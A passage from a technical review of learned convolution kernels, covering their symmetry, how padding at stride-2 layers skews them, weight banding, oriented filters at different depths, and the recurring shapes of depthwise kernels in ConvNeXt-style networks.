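where n′ and c′ are the partners of output channel n and input channel c. Each first-layer filter is then either left-right symmetric itself or has a mirror-image twin elsewhere in the layer. Averaging both sides over all channels gives the same mean kernel K̄, since reordering doesn't change an average, and so flip(K̄) ≈ K̄. For a 3×3 kernel, this means

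```
a  b  a
c  d  c
e  f  e
```

Left-right symmetry doesn't require the top row to match the bottom one, or the rows to match the columns. The kernel with rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0), (−1, −1, −1) is left-right symmetric, yet its β² is 1 and its S is only 0.31. Averaging random kernels with their mirror images lowers the expected β² only modestly, from 0.67 to 0.50. Horizontal flips can therefore explain only part of the symmetry in VGG16. By the same argument, vertical flips should lead to up-down symmetry, and rotations to quarter-turn symmetry.

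Bökman and Kahl tested how closely trained networks fit the prediction by averaging each network's weights with those of its mirrored and reordered copy. If the original and the copy match, the merged network should work as well as the original. For VGG11 on CIFAR-10, merging lowered accuracy by a relative 5.0% when the network was trained without random flips and 4.0% when it was trained with them. Adding a penalty for giving different outputs to an image and its mirror image reduced the drop to 0.2%. In that network, nearly every first-layer filter was symmetric or had a close mirror-image twin. Random flips alone therefore seem to move the weights only slightly toward the prediction.

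Studies of learned features also suggest that networks handle left-right reflection differently from other transformations. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes many rotated copies of the same feature in the early layers of InceptionV1. In the middle layers, rotated copies are less prominent and mirrored pairs, such as left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become common. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) reports that AlexNet's features change little under horizontal flips but substantially under vertical flips and quarter turns.

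That does not explain why the mean kernels in VGG16's deeper layers have the full symmetry of a square. A shared sum component would account for it, but we would then need to explain why so many kernels share that component.

### Model size

Alsallakh and colleagues also noticed that kernels become less symmetric when they drastically cut a network's capacity. They take this as a sign that symmetry needs overparameterization, meaning many more weights than the task requires. They mention the effect only in their discussion and give no measurements, so it is unclear how large it is or whether it depends on width, depth or both.

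If the smaller networks were narrower, some of the effect could come from having fewer kernels to average in each layer's mean kernel, as in the earlier comparison of VGG16's layers.

A small network may also benefit from giving up symmetry, because a mirror-image pair takes up two filters. Bökman and Kahl describe a case where this is wasteful. If every image contains an important feature in both orientations, detecting one is enough, and a small network does better to use the second filter for something else.

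Bruintjes and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect of size, but on a different property. They trained networks of four widths on CIFAR-10, and the intermediate features of the narrower ones responded more consistently when the image shifted. They suggest that having to compress information encourages this consistency. A smaller network could plausibly have more consistent features and still have a less symmetric mean kernel.

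### How an even width skews the kernels

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, traced the sharp drops in symmetry at ResNets' stride-2 layers to zero padding that the kernels meet on only two sides. Here is one row of a map six pixels wide, with a padding zero at each end, and the positions that a 3×3 kernel takes as it moves two pixels at a time:

```
column      0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
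content     0  x  x  x  x  x  x  0
step 1      *  *  *
step 2            *  *  *
step 3                  *  *  *
```

A fourth step would cover columns 6, 7 and 8, but there is no column 8, so the kernel never reaches the zero on the right. If the map is seven pixels wide, the fourth step fits and the kernel reaches both zeros.

The grids below count how many times each of the nine weights lies over padding as the kernel crosses the whole map:

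```
6×6 map (9 positions)     7×7 map (16 positions)
      5  3  3                   7  4  7
      3  0  0                   4  0  4
      3  0  0                   7  4  7
```

On the 7×7 map, the counts have square symmetry. On the 6×6 map, the weights along the top and left repeatedly fall on zeros, while the other four never do. This affects training because the gradient for a weight is a sum of error signals, each multiplied by the input value beneath that weight, so a zero adds nothing to the sum. Since values after ReLU are never negative, padding also lowers the average input to the left column relative to the right. The two columns therefore train differently even if the images have no left-right bias.

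For an output of width w′, the input width w must satisfy

w = s(w′ − 1) + k − 2p

where s is the stride, k the kernel size and p the padding on each side. With s = 2, k = 3 and p = 1, this becomes w = 2w′ − 1, so the input width has to be odd. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) derives an equivalent condition for unpadded layers from a different requirement, that rotating an image by 90° should not change which pixels the layer samples.

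ResNets halve the width five times, and the condition holds every time only if the image is one pixel wider than a multiple of 32. The usual 224 pixels shrink to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so the width is even before each halving. An image of 225 pixels shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, so the width before each halving is odd, as the condition requires.

How often a kernel meets the padding does not fully predict the size of the drop. In ResNet-18, Alsallakh and colleagues single out the strided 3×3 layers with outputs 28 and 14 pixels wide, where the kernel's left column meets padding at one in 28 and one in 14 horizontal positions. They do not single out the last strided layer, where the left column meets padding at one in seven.

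VGG16 avoids the problem because it shrinks its maps with 2×2 max pooling, which uses no padding and has no weights that could become skewed. Its mean kernels stayed mostly symmetric even when *Mind the Pad* retrained it on 225-pixel images, which its pooling layers cannot halve evenly.

### Four ways to restore the symmetry

Alsallakh and colleagues trained ResNet50 with each of four changes, and all of them made the affected mean kernels more symmetric.

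The simplest option is to use 225×225 images. *Mind the Pad* did this by adding a one-pixel border on a randomly chosen side, so the images contained no extra information. All five networks it retrained, four ResNets and a MobileNet, gained between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points of ImageNet accuracy.

Partial convolution keeps the image size but treats the padding as missing data. In *Partial Convolution based Padding*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2018) multiply the kernel's output by the number of positions the kernel covers divided by the number of those positions inside the map. At the left edge, a 3×3 kernel covers six real values, so the factor is 9/6 = 1.5. In a corner it covers four, so the factor is 9/4 = 2.25.

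*Mind the Pool*, by Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues, introduces balanced pooling. This method randomly varies how the network shrinks its feature maps during training, so the weights cannot adapt to one particular pattern of covered and uncovered edges.

Anti-aliasing blurs a map before discarding any of its values. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) gives the example of the repeating signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the signal moves by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Taking the maximum at every position, then blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ before discarding every other value, gives much closer results: 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for one position of the signal and 0.75 throughout for the other. In a strided convolution, the method applies the learned kernel at every position and skips positions only in the fixed blur that follows,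 so the learned kernel reaches the padding on all four sides.

*Mind the Pad* also tested circular padding, which fills the border with values from the opposite edge. At 224 pixels, this gave highly symmetric mean kernels even though the kernels still reached the padding on only two sides. The skew therefore mostly disappears when either the zeros or the uneven coverage is removed. The causal evidence for the effects of data, flips or model size is weaker.

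### Symmetry and consistent segmentation

Alsallakh and colleagues tested whether restoring symmetry improves a network at semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. Flipping an image should simply flip the labels, and shifting it should shift them. They compared a published segmentation network built on ResNet50 with a version they retrained using partial convolution:

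| | Zero padding | Partial convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (mean overlap with the correct regions) | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| Pixels with consistent labels after a flip | 91.42% | 93.61% |
| Pixels with consistent labels after a shift | 95.42% | 98.06% |

Inconsistent labels fell by about a quarter for flips and by more than half for shifts, while accuracy barely changed. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more symmetric kernels, but partial convolution also changes what the network computes near the edges of every map. Shifting an image moves its objects towards or away from those edges, so if the edges distort the output less, shift consistency should improve even if the kernels stay the same.

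Liu and colleagues' results make this alternative hard to dismiss. Partial convolution raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.32 points in VGG16 and 0.69 in VGG19, averaged over five runs, although neither network has strided convolutions that could skew its kernels. In their segmentation test on street scenes, its advantage was largest near the borders, rising from 0.39 points when they ignored the central third of the image in each direction to 1.25 when they ignored the central seven-eighths.

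Going from 224 to 225 pixels keeps the zero padding but does not isolate the effect of kernel symmetry either. Bökman and Kahl found that this change reduced the relative difference between ResNet50's outputs for an image and its mirror image from 0.228 to 0.162. But the new size also affects which pixels the network samples. In the six-pixel row above, the kernel's centre lands on columns 1, 3 and 5. After a flip, those positions hold the pixels from columns 6, 4 and 2, so even perfectly symmetric kernels would give different results.

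*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses circular padding and shifts that wrap around the image to separate edge effects from the effects of shrinking the maps. The segmentation test lacks this control. One could isolate the effect of the kernels by subtracting the antisymmetric part of each affected layer's mean kernel from every kernel in that layer of the trained zero-padded network. The padding, the stride and the rest of the weights would stay the same, so any gain in consistency would come from the change to the kernels.

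### Horizontal bands in the last layer

The content of photographs can also make kernels asymmetric. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found horizontal stripes in the final convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. They made the stripes visible by reducing each filter's input channels to three groups and displaying the groups as red, green and blue. The colours varied from top to bottom but hardly from left to right, so these filters depend much more on the vertical arrangement of features than on the horizontal one.

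Petrov and colleagues link the stripes to global average pooling, which replaces each final feature map with its average and so discards all information about position. They suggest that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position before pooling. AlexNet has no global average pooling and no stripes. When they removed the pooling from a simplified network, the stripes disappeared, though the network then had 49 times as many weights in its fully connected layer and overfitted. The stripes also disappeared when it was removed from InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19 still had them, so global average pooling cannot be the whole explanation.

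Another variant averaged only along the rows, which preserved vertical position. The stripes vanished from the last layer, as expected, but clear stripes remained in the layer before it, which surprised the researchers.

They also trained networks on images rotated by 90°, and the stripes became vertical in all the architectures they tried. If the software or the architecture had caused the stripes' direction, they would have stayed horizontal. The direction must therefore come from the photographs, in which vertical position evidently carries information that horizontal position does not.

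The stripes seem to conflict with the high symmetry of VGG16's last layers, assuming that it resembles VGG19 in this respect. But the symmetry score averages over input channels, while the stripes consist of differences between them. Suppose a filter looks for one feature at the top, another in the middle and a third at the bottom:

```
feature 1    feature 2    feature 3      mean
 3  3  3      0  0  0      0  0  0      1  1  1
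 0  0  0      3  3  3      0  0  0      1  1  1
 0  0  0      0  0  0      3  3  3      1  1  1
```

The three kernels have β² values of 0.58, 0.33 and 0.58, while their mean has a β² of 0. A layer of such filters would have strong stripes and a perfectly symmetric mean kernel.

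## Oriented filters in the deeper layers

Networks seem to stay sensitive to angles beyond the first few layers, even if deeper kernels become more symmetric. Studies that show images to trained networks find units tuned to particular angles well beyond the first layer. One theory also predicts oriented kernels at every depth, but it is much weaker evidence than the image studies.

### Why every layer might learn oriented kernels

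Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue from the mathematics of convolution, without relying on what photographs contain. They start from the fact that convolution cannot change the frequency of a wave. Suppose the row −1, 0, 1 slides along the wave cos(ux), where u determines how quickly the wave repeats. At position x the result is

cos(u(x + 1)) − cos(u(x − 1)) = −2 sin(u) · sin(ux)

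This is a wave of the same frequency, shifted by a quarter of a cycle and scaled by 2 sin(u). Complex numbers can express the shift and the scaling together. With e^{iux} = cos(ux) + i sin(ux), every kernel h satisfies

h ∗ e^{iux} = H(u) · e^{iux}

where H(u) is a single complex number that depends on the kernel and the frequency. A function that an operation merely multiplies by a number is an eigenfunction of that operation, so these waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution. In two dimensions there is a horizontal frequency u and a vertical frequency v, and together they give the wave a direction.

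A wave of this kind extends over the whole image, while a kernel covers only a small patch. Hadji and Wildes therefore multiply the wave by a window w, which is largest at the centre and fades outwards:

w(x, y) · e^{i(ux + vy)}

If the window is Gaussian, the real part is an even Gabor function and the imaginary part is an odd one. Each is bandpass, meaning that it responds mainly to frequencies near (u, v). A set of them with different frequencies and angles can describe any small patch of the input, so Hadji and Wildes conclude that training should lead to kernels of this form. Because the argument depends only on convolution, it should apply to every layer. It would also explain a 1986 experiment they cite, in which Ralph Linsker's networks developed oriented filters from random noise.

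The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion needs an extra assumption. Waves are eigenfunctions of convolution with every kernel, including blurs and random kernels, so this fact does not restrict which kernels a network can learn. The need to describe any input does not restrict them either, because nine kernels that each have one nonzero weight in a different position can describe any 3×3 patch exactly, and nine random kernels almost certainly can too. The theory also allows a frequency of zero, which turns the windowed wave into a Gaussian blur with no orientation.

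### Fitting Gabor functions at every depth

To test the prediction, Hadji and Wildes fitted the formula to every kernel in every layer of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16, adjusting the frequencies and the window's width. They measured the root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared difference between the fitted values and the actual weights.

Most errors were below 0.1 in all three networks. In AlexNet's first layer, the median error was under 0.04 and 95% of errors were under 0.15. In every later layer the median was under 0.02, and 95% of the errors in those layers were under 0.04. ResNet50 and VGG16 had larger errors in their first layers but similar ones after that. When Hadji and Wildes added about 6% noise to an ideal filter, it produced an error of 0.04. They concluded that all three networks learn oriented bandpass filters at every layer.

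The trouble is that an RMS error depends on the size of the weights, which are usually much smaller in deeper layers. A common rule for choosing starting weights, He initialisation, gives them a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of weights in a filter:

| Layer | Weights per filter | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 363 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50, layer 1 | 147 | 0.12 |
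| VGG16, layer 1 | 27 | 0.27 |
| VGG16, layer 2 | 576 | 0.06 |
| VGG16, layers 9 to 13 | 4,608 | 0.02 |

If the weights in a deep layer have a standard deviation of 0.02, a "fit" that sets every weight to zero has an RMS error of about 0.02, so an error of that size does not show that the kernels resemble Gabor functions. The noise comparison doesn't help, because an error of 0.04 is small for a filter with large weights but about twice the size of the weights in a kernel where they are around 0.02.

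Weight size could also explain how the errors vary between layers. Hadji and Wildes found that first-layer errors were lowest in AlexNet and highest in VGG16, and that errors fell markedly from the first layer to the second in every network. The standard deviations in the table follow the same order, and in VGG16 they also fall from the first layer to the second. This is not proof, because training changes the weights. However, Hadji and Wildes do not report dividing the errors by the size of the kernels or fitting random kernels for comparison, either of which would have made the test more convincing.

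They also showed a kernel of median error from each layer of AlexNet beside its fit, and all of these kernels are visibly oriented. This is more direct evidence, though it covers very few kernels.

Even a perfect fit would not rule out a trend towards symmetry. Take a wave that repeats every six pixels, with its peak at the centre and a very wide window. On a 3×3 grid, after scaling, it becomes

```
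1  2  1
1  2  1
1  2  1
```

This kernel fits the formula exactly, but its β² is 1/18, or about 0.06, so it would be symmetric by Frija-Altarac's count. It is also barely oriented, with an orientation index of only 0.03 for stripes that repeat every eight pixels. A layer can therefore have both good Gabor fits and low values of β².

The two accounts do conflict over flat kernels, whose weights are all nearly equal. Hadji and Wildes found some among the worst fits and suggest that learning had failed for these kernels. But a flat kernel consists only of the sum component, which Frija-Altarac treats as the main symmetric ingredient of trained kernels. If many strong deep kernels are close to flat, they are evidence against the claim that oriented kernels predominate at every depth, and it would be a mistake to dismiss them as failures.

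### A kernel's shape and a unit's tuning

Because a deep unit's response depends on all the layers before it, its tuning can differ from the shape of its kernels.

Suppose a first-layer filter detects vertical edges, and a second-layer kernel averages that filter's output over a 3×3 neighbourhood. The second kernel has square symmetry, with a β² of 0. A horizontal edge produces no response in the first layer, and therefore none in the second. The second-layer unit is tuned to vertical edges even though its own kernel has no orientation.

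A deeper filter's response depends on its input channels as well as its shape. In Lindsey and colleagues' model of the visual system, oriented units combined the outputs of round, unoriented units that lay along a line. If a kernel that detects horizontal edges acts on a channel that detects vertical edges, it responds where a vertical edge begins or ends.

Hadji and Wildes say that earlier studies missed the oriented kernels in deep layers because they looked at the combined effect of many layers rather than at individual kernels. By the same reasoning, symmetric kernels in deep layers are not evidence that the units there have lost their preference for particular angles.

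### Networks trained on tilted photographs

People and many animals distinguish small changes in angle best near vertical and horizontal, the most common orientations in photographs. *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics* (Henderson and Serences, 2021) measured how well each layer of VGG16 distinguishes such changes, to find out whether a network would acquire the same bias from its training images.

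They trained four networks on upright ImageNet photographs, four on photographs rotated by 22.5° and four on photographs rotated by 45°. A soft circular mask hid the photographs' straight borders. They also left out the usual random left-right flips, which would have mixed tilts in opposite directions.

For the test, they filtered photographs to keep only a narrow band of orientations, about 11.5° wide, and scrambled the positions of the remaining stripes. Each test set had 48 images at every whole degree from 0° to 179°. From the responses they calculated the layer's Fisher information at each angle θ:

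FI(θ) = Σ_i f_i′(θ)² / v_i(θ)

Here f_i′ is the slope of unit i's tuning curve and v_i is the variance of its response among images at the same angle. A unit contributes most on the steep sides of its tuning curve, where a small rotation changes its response a lot. At the peak the slope is zero, so the unit contributes nothing.

They then compared the information near vertical and horizontal with the information at angles in between:

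bias = (FI_peak − FI_baseline) / (FI_peak + FI_baseline)

A bias of 0.5, for example, means three times as much information near the favoured angles.

In a standard pretrained VGG16, the bias was close to zero in the first three convolutional layers. From the fourth onwards it was significantly larger than in networks with random weights, and it grew with depth, becoming more than five times as large as in the random networks at the deepest layer. Many units in the middle and deep layers preferred vertical or horizontal, and these were generally the most narrowly tuned. Some of them were in the first fully connected layer, so orientation tuning is still present after all the convolutions.

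Rotating the training photographs rotated the bias by the same amount. Networks trained on photographs rotated by 45° were best at distinguishing angles near the two diagonals, and those trained on photographs rotated by 22.5° favoured angles tilted by 22.5°. The bias therefore comes mainly from the photographs and not from the square pixel grid, which was the same in every network. The random networks showed a faint preference for vertical and horizontal in their later layers, so the architecture may also contribute slightly.

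Whether the bias grows with depth is less certain. When Henderson and Serences tested the pretrained network with fine gratings instead of filtered photographs, a large share of first-layer units already responded most strongly to vertical or horizontal gratings, and this share changed little in later layers. They suggest that the early layers' small receptive fields make them insensitive to the coarse patterns that dominate the filtered photographs. On another measure of how well a layer separates neighbouring angles, the biases were similar in the middle and late layers and did not increase continually.

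A rising bias also does not mean that units are becoming more selective, since a layer with sharply tuned units spread evenly over all angles would have no bias. The finding that deep layers of VGG16 contain narrowly tuned units is more useful for the question of symmetry, because VGG16 is one of the two networks in which Frija-Altarac found mainly symmetric kernels.

Networks other than VGG16 also prefer common angles. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* measured how much the response of a whole layer changes when an image rotates slightly, and found that three networks trained on ImageNet had patterns of sensitivity similar to those of humans.

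### Curve detectors

The best-studied direction-selective units beyond the first layer are the curve detectors of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten of them in layer mixed3b, several convolutions into the network. Each responds most strongly to curves facing in one direction, and its response falls off gradually as the curve turns. The preferred directions of curve detectors cover 360° instead of the 180° needed for straight lines, because a half turn leaves a line looking the same but makes an upward arc bulge downwards.

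They tested one unit in detail. It was active in only 11% of cases across the dataset. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the unit's responses, and the patches that excited it most were nearly all curves at its preferred angle. Curves more than 45° away from that angle produced its most negative values before ReLU. Drawings of simple curves could raise its response to 24 standard deviations above average, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference.

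Weak responses were harder to interpret. Cammarata and colleagues estimated that clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation, and they attribute the rest partly to faint curves that the hand sorting missed. The unit is not a perfect curve detector, because it also responded to some straight edges and tiny changes to a drawn curve could alter its response sharply, but its response clearly depends on direction.

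In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves, then rebuilt the method in an artificial network. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers. Those in the first two also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, and Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, so in this respect selectivity for direction increases with depth.

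Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, offer an explanation for the echoes. They used a method that represents a concept by a group of directions in a layer's activity instead of by single units. One group covered curves at every angle, and they split its activity into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve makes a full turn. The first three held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The second wave has the same value for a curve and for its half turn, so a unit that draws heavily on it will respond to both. Take a unit whose response to a curve at angle θ from its preferred one is

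ReLU(cos θ + 1.5 cos 2θ)

This is 2.5 at the preferred angle, 0 at a quarter turn and 0.5 at a half turn, which is a weak echo.

The ten units leave gaps between their preferred directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe a layer's activity using a small number of features at a time. Some of its features matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several of the gaps by responding to directions that no single unit covered. Counting tuned units can therefore underestimate how much information about angle a layer represents.

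Direction also matters for patterns other than curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond where fine detail changes to coarse detail in a particular direction. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in vision transformers, which are not built from stacks of convolutions and combine information from different parts of an image mainly through attention. Hadji and Wildes's argument from convolution is therefore unlikely to fully explain selectivity in deeper layers.

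### One orientation within each filter

In the thesis, Frija-Altarac found orientation in the deep kernels themselves. The gradients within a strong filter tend to lie along one line, with some pointing in opposite directions. This pattern appears in the middle and deep layers of both VGG16 and ResNet50.

To find the direction of the line, Frija-Altarac treats each gradient as a point on a plane and calculates the direction in which the points vary most. Suppose a filter has four kernels with gradients (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is zero. Their covariance matrix, which records how much the two coordinates vary and how far they vary together, is

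```
2.5  1.0
1.0  0.5
```

Its main eigenvector points 22.5° away from horizontal, and 97% of the variation lies along that line. This is the filter's dominant orientation.

Opposite gradients make a filter sensitive to boundaries between features. If it applies a kernel K to channel A and −K to channel B, the sum is

K ∗ A − K ∗ B = K ∗ (A − B)

so it detects places where A becomes stronger relative to B in a certain direction. A first-layer filter that responds to an edge between red and blue works in the same way. Deeper in the network, A and B might be two textures, and the filter would then respond to the border between them.

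The evidence for this pattern is mainly plots of the ten strongest filters in each layer. The thesis does not report what share of the variation lies along the main line in a typical filter, or how that share compares with random kernels. In the last layers the dominant orientation is mostly vertical, which Frija-Altarac links to weight banding, the horizontal stripes described earlier.

### Alignment between layers

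Frija-Altarac also compared the dominant orientation of each filter with the gradient directions of the kernels that receive its output in the next layer, giving more weight to kernels with a large antisymmetric part. In a random network, all angular differences are about equally common. In every pair of neighbouring layers in trained VGG16, differences near 0° and 180° are the most common and differences near 90° the least. For example, the output of a filter that detects vertical edges tends to go to kernels that also detect vertical edges.

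Frija-Altarac measured this only in VGG16, where only ReLU and pooling come between the 3×3 layers. In ResNet50, 1×1 convolutions and shortcuts come between the 3×3 layers, so a kernel often has no single earlier filter to compare it with. Whether the alignment occurs in other designs is unknown.

The comparison also lacks a control for orientations that are common throughout a layer. If 80% of the filters in one layer and 80% of the kernels in the next have a vertical gradient, and the rest have a horizontal one, random pairing would make 68% of the pairs parallel (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 32% perpendicular. The last layers of VGG16 could therefore appear aligned just because most of their filters have a vertical gradient. Repeating the measurement with shuffled connections between filters and kernels would show how much of the alignment goes beyond this effect.

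### Why perpendicular kernels pass on less

Frija-Altarac connects the alignment with the way successive gradient kernels weaken a signal. A gradient kernel that points in direction φ is a mixture of the horizontal and vertical ones:

∇_φ = cos φ · ∇_x + sin φ · ∇_y

At a smooth, straight edge where brightness rises in direction α, the horizontal kernel's response is proportional to cos α and the vertical kernel's to sin α. The response of the mixture is therefore proportional to

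cos α cos φ + sin α sin φ = cos(α − φ)

The output of the first kernel forms a ridge along the edge. Its values rise in direction α on one side of the ridge and fall on the other. A second gradient kernel therefore contributes another cosine, and ReLU keeps whichever side gives a positive result. With the kernels pointing in directions φ₁ and φ₂, the strength of the output is proportional to

cos(α − φ₁) · |cos(α − φ₂)|

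provided that the first cosine is positive. If the first kernel matches the edge, so that φ₁ = α, this becomes |cos(φ₁ − φ₂)|.

The worked example from the beginning follows this rule. The Prewitt operator turned its patch into a map in which every row was 0, 30, 30, 0. Applying a second gradient kernel and ReLU gives these rows:

| Angle between the two kernels | Output |
|---|---|
| 0° | 90, 0 |
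| 45° | 64, 0 |
| 90° | 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 90 |

The output is equally strong at 0° and 180°, which fits the two peaks in VGG16.

Frija-Altarac tested the rule on a disc, a single bright pixel and random noise, and found the greatest loss at right angles each time. The loss need not be total. For a single bright pixel, two perpendicular Prewitt kernels, each followed by ReLU, produce an output whose overall size (the square root of its summed squares) is √6, about 56% of the √19 produced by two parallel ones. The output disappears completely only when the image has no corners, line ends or other variation along the edge.

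The cosine rule makes the alignment plausible, but it doesn't show that training aligns kernels because this avoids the loss. Corners and line ends can be useful for recognising objects, and a network could amplify a weak response to them with larger weights. The alignment might instead arise because an edge detector's output varies little along the edge, which gives training less variation to learn from in that direction.

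The rule also applies only to the gradient part of a kernel. The sum component averages the previous filter's output the same way whatever that filter's orientation, so it can pass on responses to vertical and horizontal edges equally well. In layers where most strong kernels are symmetric, information about angles can therefore reach the next layer without the kernels being aligned.

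## Networks that use the same few filter shapes at every depth

Kernel shape is much easier to study in depthwise networks such as ConvNeXt than in VGG16 or ResNet50. Their trained kernels fall into a few recognisable types that recur from the first depthwise layer to the last. The proportions of these types can still change with depth, so the symmetry trend depends on how common each type is in each layer.

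### One kernel per channel

In a depthwise layer, each channel c has a single kernel K_c, and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the results:

Y_n = Σ_c W_{n,c} (K_c ∗ X_c)

Each weight W_{n,c} is a single number. If no other step comes between the depthwise convolution and the weighted sum over channels, together they are equivalent to an ordinary convolutional layer in which all the kernels acting on channel c are multiples of one shape. A depthwise version of one of VGG16's deepest layers would have 512 kernels instead of 262,144.

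A ConvNeXt block starts with a 7×7 depthwise convolution, followed by a normalisation step. A 1×1 convolution then increases the number of channels, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU is applied, and a second 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels again. Finally, the block adds its input to the result. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) point out in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* that only the depthwise step combines values from different positions. The Tiny version of ConvNeXt V2, a later revision, has 18 such blocks and 6,624 depthwise kernels in total.

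Some of the network's spatial filtering happens outside the depthwise kernels. An ordinary convolution first cuts the image into 4×4 patches, and strided convolutions shrink the maps between groups of blocks. The first depthwise layer therefore works on a map that is already a quarter of the image's width and height, so it is not the counterpart of VGG16's first layer.

### Sorting a million kernels

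Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million 7×7 kernels and as many 5×5 kernels from trained depthwise networks. They subtracted each kernel's average weight from it and scaled the result to an energy of 1. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, to encode each kernel as a single number between 0 and 1.

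Decoding 500 evenly spaced numbers gave a continuous spectrum of kernel shapes, and the researchers labelled the most common stretches of it by eye:

- *On-centre* and *off-centre* kernels resemble a difference of Gaussians (DoG), a narrow Gaussian minus a wider one, or its negative.
- *Crosses*, also in two signs, have strong weights along the middle row and column. The sum exp(−x²/2σ²) + exp(−y²/2σ²) comes close to their shape, though the real ones are stronger at the centre.
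- *First derivatives* are positive on one side and negative on the other, either horizontally or vertically.
- *Second derivatives* look like bar detectors and are the rarest type.

To sort a real kernel, they compared it with 10,000 decoded shapes and accepted the best match if its cosine similarity was above 0.7 for 7×7 kernels, or 0.8 for 5×5 ones. These are the shares of 7×7 kernels that passed:

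| Network | Kernels matched |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 97% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 82% |
| HorNet Tiny | 81% |
| MogaNet Small | 79% |
| ConvMixer | 57% |

The threshold is fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.7 means that the matched shape accounts for only 49% (0.7²) of the variation in the kernel's weights. But a random 7×7 kernel would almost never pass, so the high percentages reflect structure that training produced.

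Subtracting the average weight matters more for symmetry, because it removes the sum component. A derivative with a large constant added to every weight would still count as a derivative here, although its β² could be low. Babaiee and colleagues also summed the original weights in each kernel of ConvNeXt V2, and the sums for first derivatives centred on zero, so most derivatives in that network probably don't contain a large constant.

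Random samples of kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, all ordinary convolutional networks, showed no visible structure. Kernel size may partly explain this, because a 3×3 grid has little room for a recognisable pattern. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) reports that the kernels looked smooth and redundant in every layer of an ordinary VGG-11 trained on ImageNet with 7×7 kernels.

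The clean shapes also depend on the training data. When Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvMixer on CIFAR-10, or on just ten ImageNet categories with no protection against overfitting, its kernels had no clear patterns. Starting weights matter too. ConvMixer kernels that started as DoGs, crosses and derivatives mostly kept those shapes, which raised the share of matched kernels from 57% to 96% after 50 passes through ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.0%, though they ran this experiment only once.

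### Moving frozen kernels between networks

If networks keep arriving at the same shapes, one network's kernels should work in another. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues propose that there are general sets of filters for visual data, and that depthwise kernels tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter had already provided some evidence for this in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022), where they found that the way weights vary together in a small network's depthwise kernels can be used to set good starting weights for larger networks.

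The main test repeats a 2014 experiment in which Jason Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects. They trained a network on one half, froze its early layers and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Accuracy fell as they froze more layers, which many researchers took as evidence that deep layers are specialised. Babaiee and colleagues did the same with the depthwise kernels of ConvNeXt Tiny and found no drop in accuracy, even with all 18 depthwise layers frozen.

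Yosinski and colleagues froze entire layers, including the weights that mix channels. The ConvNeXt Tiny experiment froze only the depthwise kernels, which make up about 325,000 of the network's 28 million weights, or roughly 1%, and left the rest free to adapt. Its result shows that the spatial kernels are general, but a deep layer could still be specialised in how it combines channels.

Babaiee and colleagues also moved kernels between six smaller datasets, using ConvNeXt Femto, a smaller version of the network. These are the accuracies on Oxford Pets, which has about 4,000 training photographs of cats and dogs:

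| Source of the frozen depthwise kernels | Accuracy on Pets |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 36.3% |
| Pets | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | 56.0% |
| Food photographs | 61.9% |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 63.9% |

Kernels trained on photographs of food worked better on pets than kernels trained on pets did, so the subject matter clearly does not need to be similar. Kernels trained on Pets lowered accuracy on food by 9.1 percentage points compared with kernels trained on food. The kernels from small datasets had evidently not converged to the same general set. This fits the messy ConvMixer kernels from CIFAR-10 better than it fits the claim that kernels converge "regardless of the specific dataset".

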